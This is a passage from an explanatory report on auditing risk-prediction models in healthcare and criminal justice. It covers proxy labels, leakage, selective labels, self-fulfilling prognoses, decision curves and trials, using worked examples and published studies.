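| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| Brier score | 0.211 | 0.224 |

The model that underestimates the second group's risk scores better on all three measures and on a check of calibration within each group. More records of the same kind or access to the model's weights would not help, because the fault is in the records. The auditor needs another measurement of the outcome or information about how the hospital produced the records.

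Outcomes and test data can be faulty in three main ways. The recorded outcome may stand in for the one that matters (a proxy label). The data may contain information that would not be available when making a real prediction (leakage). Or the records may give outcomes only for people whom someone chose to accept (selective labels).

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm on the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

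The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit comparing the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

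But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, lack of time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are.

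To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models with the same inputs and method, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

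| Outcome used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, so a developer could have defended any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

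The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to train the model on an index of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of the label would have approved cost as the label, because cost is easy to measure reliably and predicts the use of care well. That seems right, since sicker patients cost more on average and this correlation does not reveal that the relation between cost and sickness differs between groups.

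### The 2026 re-audit

Modenesi and colleagues audited the same algorithm using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real ones. They converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then looked for errors in small groups of patients whose features predict illness in similar ways.

Overall, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, and the records showed 1.36. This match is weak evidence because the researchers had fitted the conversion to other records from the same dataset. The prediction was 0.78 conditions too low in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. That pocket held a third of the patient-years (a patient-year is one patient's data for one year). The predictions were 0.19 to 0.72 conditions too high in the four healthier pockets. The largest error was among the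 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the patients had 7.7.

The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. One reason is that the high blood pressure pocket, where the score was too low for both groups, held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white patient-years. If the other four pockets are treated as a single group, this explains only about 0.2 of the 0.65, so most of the gap lies within pockets. In the high blood pressure pocket, the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for white patients, and raising every prediction there by the same amount would not remove that difference.

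Changing the label to the number of conditions worked better. The resulting model had an average error of less than 0.25 in each of the five pockets and an overall racial gap of 0.13. The comparison also exposed an error that the original study was not meant to find. A model trained on costs overestimated the number of conditions women had by 0.73 more than it did for men, while the model trained on conditions showed no such gap.

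### When the better outcome is also imperfect

Modenesi and colleagues could find these errors only because the data included measures of illness as well as cost. But a count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy of illness, since doctors record only what they diagnose.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows how much a faulty label can matter, using a US health survey that gave everyone a blood test for diabetes. A model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes underestimated the actual risk in every racial group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In an earlier section's diabetes example, adding race as an input corrected the error for Asian Americans. This model also used race, but that could not correct the error because the label was at fault. If doctors also miss more chronic conditions in Black patients, the real gap in illness between Black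 and white patients with the same care-management score is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found, in the same synthetic records, that the error rates of cost as a sign of illness differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. If an auditor estimated how often this proxy is wrong and applied a single correction to everyone, the correction would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups.

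When a developer has only a proxy for the true outcome, using fewer inputs can help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes simple and complex models trained on the costs in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, then tested on whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some inputs could make the predictions more accurate and fairer. This can happen when an input such as past spending predicts future spending partly because it reflects access to care. An audit against costs would favour keeping such an input. To choose which inputs to drop, the developer needs evidence about the true outcome, at least from a small sample.

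### Types of leakage

A proxy label measures the wrong thing. With leakage, the outcome may be the right one, but the test is too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types, in three groups:

- **Overlap between training and test data.** The developer has no separate test set, prepares the data or selects inputs before splitting off the test cases, or leaves copies of the same case on both sides of the split.
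- **Inputs that give the outcome away.** One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it.
- **Test cases that differ from those the claim is about.** Some may be older than the training cases, some may come from the same patients, or the hard cases may be missing. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the most difficult to diagnose.

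Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had found leakage in a total of 294 studies across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. The list doesn't show how common leakage is, because it includes only reviews that found errors. It probably also misses many cases, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

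Four papers in leading political science journals reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. A check of the code found leakage in all four that nobody could have found by reading the papers alone. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After these errors were corrected, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

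### How much each type inflates the AUC

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much errors in testing change the AUC on 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, Roth compared the AUC from a correct test with the AUC from a version containing one deliberate error.

| Error | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs before splitting the data | No more than 0.005 |
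| Using test performance to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing among several model configurations by test performance | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

Rescaling, which textbooks often use as their main example of leakage, made almost no difference. Picking the best result mattered much more. If ten versions of a model are equally good, and their measured AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.046 too high on average. This noise shrinks as the test data grow. Roth found that the gain from choosing a seed disappeared by 5,000 cases, but half the datasets had fewer than about 1,900.

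Duplicates could distort the results even more, raising the AUC by over 0.07 in extreme settings. The effect was largest in models that can memorise individual cases, such as decision trees.

Random splitting hides errors that involve time. If a lender splits ten years of data at random, the model trains on cases from later years than some of those it has to predict. Roth found that this added 0.023 to the AUC on average in 14 datasets with genuine dates. An auditor who also split the cases at random would repeat the mistake and see nothing unusual.

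Testing the model on data collected after it was finished reveals most of these errors. It may not reveal an input that discloses the outcome, because the new records may contain the same input. Roth's experiments did not cover this type of error.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

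One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the input can reflect that suspicion. Suppose 85% of patients with sepsis have an antibiotic order before sepsis is confirmed, and 10% of patients without sepsis have one. A model that simply flagged every patient with an order would have an AUC of about 0.88, the average of its sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.90). Yet it would flag patients with sepsis only after a doctor had acted. External validation would not reveal this, because doctors at other hospitals also order antibiotics when they suspect an infection.

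An auditor can test for this problem by discarding every prediction made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Epic model at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, for those made before any sign of treatment. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases.

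Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspects some of the model's data reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals with other workflows had reported benefits to patients. Patients could benefit even if the model's AUC is poor, but showing this would require evidence about their outcomes.

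Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis). So the second version does far more than repeat what doctors already suspect. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

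The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a correct warning about a case that nobody recognised or treated would count as a false alarm. Alerts could also prompt doctors to place those orders, which would turn the patient into a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

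Second, they left out sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of all cases. At that threshold, only 13% of the patients flagged there had sepsis.

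The definition of sepsis also affects how much a model's performance depends on doctors' actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that when the researchers used only predictions made before orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, AUC dropped slightly under one definition and did not drop under two others. An auditor should therefore try several definitions and cut-off times.

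### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Doctors' actions help determine how a case is labelled in a sepsis study, while in lending and bail, earlier decisions determine whether there is an outcome to label. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a US judge may set bail that the defendant must pay to be released, and only people who are released can miss their trial or commit another crime. Which defendants have an outcome to record can therefore depend on their money as well as on the judge's view of the risk.

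Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half have a stable home, which the judge learns in court but the records omit. Defendants with a stable home have a 10% risk of reoffending, and the others have a 50% risk.

| | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Stable home | 400, of whom 40 reoffend | 100, of whom 10 would reoffend |
| No stable home | 100, of whom 50 reoffend | 400, of whom 200 would reoffend |
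| Total | 500, of whom 90 reoffend (18%) | 500, of whom 210 would reoffend (42%) |

A model trained on the released defendants gives everyone a risk of 18%. An audit of released defendants finds it perfectly calibrated, but the average risk among all 1,000 defendants is 30%. A court that released everyone with a score below 20% would release all 1,000 and expect 180 to reoffend, but 300 would.

The problem arises because the judge used a fact that the model lacks. If the judge had relied only on recorded facts, released and detained people with the same recorded facts would have the same average risk. The auditor could then estimate the risk of detained people from the outcomes of similar people who were released, as long as the judge had released some people with each set of recorded facts.

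Published evaluations often have this limitation. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) compares a statistical model with the VPRAI, a pretrial risk tool, using only defendants the court released. The model's average predicted risk was 19.4% for those who missed court or reoffended and 13.4% for those who did not. These figures don't show how well either method would predict outcomes for defendants the court detained.

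Retraining can make the problem worse, because a model in use determines which outcomes its developer sees next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts has a good outcome. The new data then contain only good outcomes, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, which can be arbitrarily far from the right one.

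### Filling in the missing outcomes

A common response is to predict the missing outcomes with another model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this to compare groups, because it treats comparing only accepted people as naive. But if the second model is also trained only on accepted people, it can repeat the original error. In the bail example, it would estimate detained defendants' risk at 18% instead of 42%.

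*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging, 2026) tested three kinds of model with five methods of handling cases in which Pennsylvania courts had denied bail. Each method rested on an assumption that the data could not confirm. The choice of method changed the predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. An auditor who reports results under only one assumption may therefore hide the largest source of uncertainty.

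### Bounds on what the records can show

Simple arithmetic shows how much is unknown without any such assumption. If a share a of cases have known outcomes, and the event occurred in a share r of those, the rate among all cases lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The lower bound assumes that none of the hidden cases would have the event, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would. In the example, a is 0.5 and r is 0.18, so the rate lies between 9% and 59%. The model's 18% could therefore be as much as 9 points too high or 41 points too low. If the auditor assumes that detained people are at least as risky as released ones, the lower bound rises to 18%, which rules out an overestimate, but the upper bound stays at 59%.

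Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions an evaluation strategy that uses these differences to avoid filling in every missing outcome. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and a more lenient judge faces 1,000 similar defendants. This judge releases all 500 with a stable home and 400 of the others, and 250 of these 900 reoffend. Depending on how many of the 100 defendants not released would have reoffended, the rate among all 1,000 is between 25% and 35%. Because the cases were assigned at random, the same range applies to the stricter judge's defendants, apart from sampling error.

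The lenient judge's cases also allow a fair comparison between the model and the stricter judge. The auditor uses the model to select which 500 of the 900 released defendants to keep free, and counts how many of them reoffended. Since the model gives everyone the same score, the selection is random, and about 139 of the 500 reoffend, compared with 90 of those the stricter judge released. The stricter judge does better than the model, which an audit of that judge's cases alone could not have shown.

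A lender can also approve some applicants at random from among those it would normally reject. With the numbers from the bail example, approving 100 of the 500 rejected applicants would let it estimate the overall default rate to within about five percentage points, but about 42 of them would default. Courts and hospitals can rarely experiment like this, because a random decision could deprive someone of their liberty or their life.

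Expert judgement is sometimes the only substitute for an observed outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* examines predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. It applies the standard measures to patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it compares predictions with clinicians' estimates of what would have happened. These estimates may reflect the same beliefs that guided the original treatment, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with observed outcomes. An auditor should report the two separately.

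## Can an accurate, well-calibrated model make decisions worse?

Doctors' past decisions affect which outcomes an auditor can see. Once doctors start using a model, its predictions affect the outcomes too. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to give an effective treatment, fewer patients have the predicted outcome. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment, the prognosis is more likely to come true. A model can therefore predict well while its use harms patients.

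### A model that ranks better as more patients die

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to patients who are likely to live long enough to justify them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get low scores and doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps most.

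Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast tumours. When all 200 receive radiotherapy, 80 in the slow group and 50 in the fast group survive. The model learns these rates, and the doctors then treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. The fast group, with a predicted survival of 50%, therefore goes untreated, and only 20 of its patients survive.

| | Everyone treated | Fast group untreated, original model | Fast group untreated, refitted model |
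|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival (slow, fast) | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 80%, 20% |
| Actual survival (slow, fast) | 80%, 50% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Survivors | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.160 |

When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. At first, 80 of the 130 survivors have the higher score and 50 of the 70 patients who die have the lower one, so the AUC is 0.66. Under the new policy, 30 more patients die, but the AUC rises to 0.80 because 80 of the 100 survivors have the higher score and 80 of the 100 patients who die have the lower one.

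Monitoring calibration would reveal that survival in the fast group was 30 points lower than predicted. But the usual remedy for lost calibration is to refit the model to recent outcomes. The refitted model gives the fast group a 20% chance of survival, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC and Brier score are better than the original model's were when the hospital approved it. It also makes treating the fast group look even less worthwhile, and the new records include no treated patients from that group whose outcomes could show otherwise.

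### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under the following assumptions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one feature the model uses are all yes-or-no.
- Before the model, either everyone or nobody received the treatment.
- Afterwards, doctors treat only patients whose score is above a threshold, and this separates the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is ever certain.

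A model is called self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as it was before, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. A model that meets both definitions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows. If doctors give a treatment only to patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the AUC cannot fall. If everyone used to receive the treatment and the group that loses it was benefiting, the model also harms that group. The proof doesn't depend on the original AUC, so even excellent results in external validation don't rule out this kind of harm.

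A falling AUC can be just as misleading. Suppose a model correctly estimates that, without treatment, 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 each have a 10% risk. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks but lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

Under these assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treat and what they did before.

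| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose this scheme only for checking afterwards whether a model introduced without proper evaluation did harm. The proof doesn't cover hospitals that already treat some patients and not others, as most do. But models can do harm with ordinary treatments. In simulations of treatments that help on average, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, and harm did not require large differences in the treatment's effect between groups. Doctors also use real scores in this way, such as the Manchester score for small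 cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment expected to be futile.

### Why a useful model may lose its calibration

A second theorem concerns a model that is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat the two groups differently. Such a model stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the treatment does not affect the outcome.

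A calibrated model's average score equals the share of patients with the outcome. If the model is applied to the same kinds of patient before and after deployment, its average score stays the same. So if it is calibrated both times, that share cannot have changed. The same is true among patients with any given score. For example, a 50% prediction of survival for the fast group can't be right both when half of them survive and when a fifth do.

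A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment does not improve the outcome it predicts, but it can still improve treatment decisions in other ways. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such a model is not useful for these decisions. Suppose radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours and the hospital had withheld it from that group instead. Survival would have stayed at 80% and 50%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

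With more than two kinds of patient, a model can also stay calibrated while the new policy helps some patients with a given score and harms others equally. A loss of calibration doesn't show whether the policy did harm either, because outcomes may have become better or worse than predicted.

### Risks under current care

A model trained on ordinary medical records estimates risk "under current care" (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Risk Assessment*). The estimate reflects the treatment that similar patients received, which is why asthma appeared to protect the pneumonia patients. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers did not account for statins that patients started during follow-up, so a patient's predicted risk may be low partly because similar patients later took the drug.

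Adding the treatment to the model as an input doesn't solve this. PREDICT, a model based on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, includes whether a patient takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it predicts a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. She should not stop taking it, because the difference probably reflects the health problems that lead doctors to prescribe the drug.

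To decide on a treatment, a doctor would ideally know the patient's risk with it and without it. In the fast group, survival is 50% with treatment and 20% without, and the original model supplied only the first figure. Models that estimate both need data from a trial that randomised the treatment, or records that include every important factor affecting both the doctor's choice and the outcome. An auditor of such a model has to check its predictions for a treatment policy that may never have been used, and ordinary calibration data aren't enough for that.

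### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which a developer fits a model and using the model changes the data. For example, a route predicted to be the fastest may become congested because many drivers take it. A bank that charges more interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk may make them more likely to default.

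A developer who keeps refitting a model may arrive at predictions that come true when people act on them, but more than one set of predictions can come true this way. Suppose the hospital treats everyone with a predicted survival above 40%. If the model predicts 50% survival for the fast group, doctors treat them and 50% survive. If it predicts 20%, doctors don't treat them and 20% survive. Both models are perfectly calibrated in use, but the second has the better AUC and Brier score even though 30 more patients die when doctors follow it.

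In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the outcomes. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, introduced earlier, is meant to measure the value of decisions directly. For n patients and a threshold t,

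net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the weight t/(1 − t) from the rule that, at the threshold, the expected gain from treating a patient equals the expected loss. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. The table makes the same comparison for the two-level model from the first section, which gave 200 patients a risk of 40% and 800 a risk of 2.5%.

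| Threshold | Two-level model | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.050 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.800 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, using the model instead of treating everyone avoids 780 needless treatments per 1,000 patients but misses 20 complications. Each missed complication counts as much as 19 needless treatments, so the 20 together offset 380 of the treatments avoided. The model's advantage is equivalent to avoiding 400 needless treatments without missing any complications.

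In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) say that doctors can use a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of thresholds. Researchers should choose that range in advance, because otherwise they can emphasise the part of the curve where their model does best. A 2026 review of models that predict the success of fertility treatment, *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, found twelve studies with decision curves, none of which had fixed its thresholds in advance.

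The calculation also assumes that treatment is worth the same to every patient with the outcome, and that the recorded outcome doesn't depend on treatment. This is reasonable for ADNEX, because a tumour is malignant or benign whatever the surgeon decides. It fails in the radiotherapy example, where the hospital regards patients who will survive as the ones worth treating. At the 60% threshold, t/(1 − t) is 1.5, and the original records give:

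treat only the slow group: 80/200 − 20/200 × 1.5 = 0.25

treat everyone: 130/200 − 70/200 × 1.5 = 0.125

Decision curve analysis would therefore recommend the policy that results in 30 more deaths. The analysis assumes that all 50 survivors in the fast group would have survived without treatment, when only 20 would have.

### Trials of model-guided care

The most reliable way to find out whether a model helps is to randomise its use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and the rest do not. Comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients shows the combined effect of the model and how people respond to it. Randomising individual patients is less reliable, because a doctor who has seen the model's scores for some patients may treat others differently too.

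Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other things change at the same time. According to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they introduced an early-warning system. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk reduces this to 18%. Other differences between the periods could explain some of the remaining fall. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* reports that the only studies suggesting that pressure injury prediction tools help patients were not randomised.

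Some randomised trials have found large benefits. CONCERN, an early-warning system, was tested in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used it and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system's scores depend on how often and when nurses check a patient. The trial shows that acting on these scores helped. An auditor might still fault such a model for only repeating what staff already suspect, as the first Epic sepsis model seemed to do, but the rest of the team may not know what a nurse suspects.

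*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) also reports success in a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An algorithm analyzed patients' electrocardiograms and alerted the physicians to patients at high risk of dying.

In other trials the model predicted well but patients did no better. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) used a risk score to find patients likely to develop kidney injury, and randomised 180 of them to usual care or an early visit from a kidney specialist. The score performed as expected, with 16% of the patients developing moderate or severe injury, compared with 12% in earlier data. But the early visits did not reduce kidney damage. Injury of any severity occurred in 42% of the patients who had an early visit and 36% of those who had usual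 care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the patients' own doctors often ignored the advice. They fully followed 41% of the specialists' recommendations about drugs and fluids in the early-visit group, compared with 68% in usual care, where specialists came only after a problem appeared. The advice may also have been ineffective that early. The trial was too small to detect modest effects on severe injury or death.

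Doctors might not act on an accurate score. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a Dutch trial with 1,303 emergency patients. The score predicted death within 31 days with an AUC of 0.84, while the doctors' own impressions reached at most 0.76. Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients, and 45 patients died in each group. The doctors saw the score after making a preliminary plan, which may have limited its influence.

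In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) gave doctors predictions of whether a transplanted kidney would fail within a year, to prompt conversations about what to do next. In the model group, 39% of patients reported such a conversation, compared with 40% in usual care. Better predictions are unlikely to help in settings like these unless the hospital also changes what staff do with them.

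### The objection that trials are slow and costly

Few models go through such tests. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

Trials take a long time. Churpek and colleagues took from March 2019 to August 2024 to enrol 180 patients, partly because of the pandemic. A vendor may release several new versions of a model in that time, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Trials that measure deaths also need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group, and more if they randomise whole wards.

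Hospitals can reduce the cost of a trial by using records they already keep and switching the model on in randomly chosen wards. If a hospital plans to introduce a model gradually anyway, it can randomise the order in which wards receive it.

Auditors can also calculate the best and worst possible effects of a policy before any trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) is an example of this approach. In the radiotherapy example, the original records contain no untreated patients, so anywhere from none to all of the fast group might survive without treatment, and total survivors could number between 80 and 180. Assuming that radiotherapy never shortens life lowers the upper limit to 130, the number who survive when everyone is treated. The hospital could therefore have known in advance that its policy could not save lives and might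 cause up to 50 more deaths. If it still thought that avoiding side effects might justify the change, it would need a trial to find out how many more patients would die.

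## Which further tests find what the measures miss, and how well do they work?

A randomised trial can show that a model harms patients, but its results come late and don't identify the fault. Cheaper tests check for particular defects, and most can start before anyone uses the model. Some need only the data, while others require the auditor to query the model, rerun its training or inspect its internals. Nearly all work better when somebody already suspects what is wrong.

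### Auditing the dataset

A model can learn a shortcut only if the cue predicts the label and the model can detect the cue in its input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, built an audit called G-AUDIT on these two conditions. The auditor needs the inputs, the labels and whatever else the records say about each case, such as the hospital or the patient's age, but no finished model. For each of these attributes, the auditor computes two numbers:

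1. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. In symbols it is H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is entropy, which equals one bit for a fair coin flip.
2. Detectability measures how well a separate model, trained for this purpose, can predict the attribute from the input alone.

If the disease changes the image, the auditor trains separate models for patients with and without the disease. Otherwise a model could seem to identify a hospital when it only detected a disease that is common there.

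In the earlier scan example, 80% of patients with the scanner's tag had the disease, compared with 20% of patients without the tag. The tag therefore has a utility of 0.28 bits, and it is also easy to detect. The same is true of the lesion, so the two would rank about equally if the records listed both. Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone with medical knowledge has to judge which high-ranking attributes are legitimate.

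The researchers tried the method on 25,331 pictures of skin lesions. The most suspicious attributes were the year of the picture and its height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. The models could still detect the original dimensions after the researchers resized every picture, probably because the dimensions reflect the camera or the clinic. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035, but its detectability was only 0.11.

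A utility of 0.05 is more harmful than it looks. With two equally common labels, it corresponds to a yes-or-no cue that matches the label about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial cue of similar utility, trained a model, and tested it on pictures in which the cue indicated the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real cue is more likely to lose its link with the disease than to reverse it.

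They also audited excerpts from medical notes that people had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

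G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* explains shortcut learning with the example of rulers, which often appear in pictures from cancer clinics because doctors use them to track tumours. The skin lesion audit had no column for rulers, so it could have flagged them only through another attribute, such as image size. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their method would have automatically found the chest drains that other researchers noticed by hand, but this is true only if the dataset records which patients had a drain.

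### Changing the suspected cue

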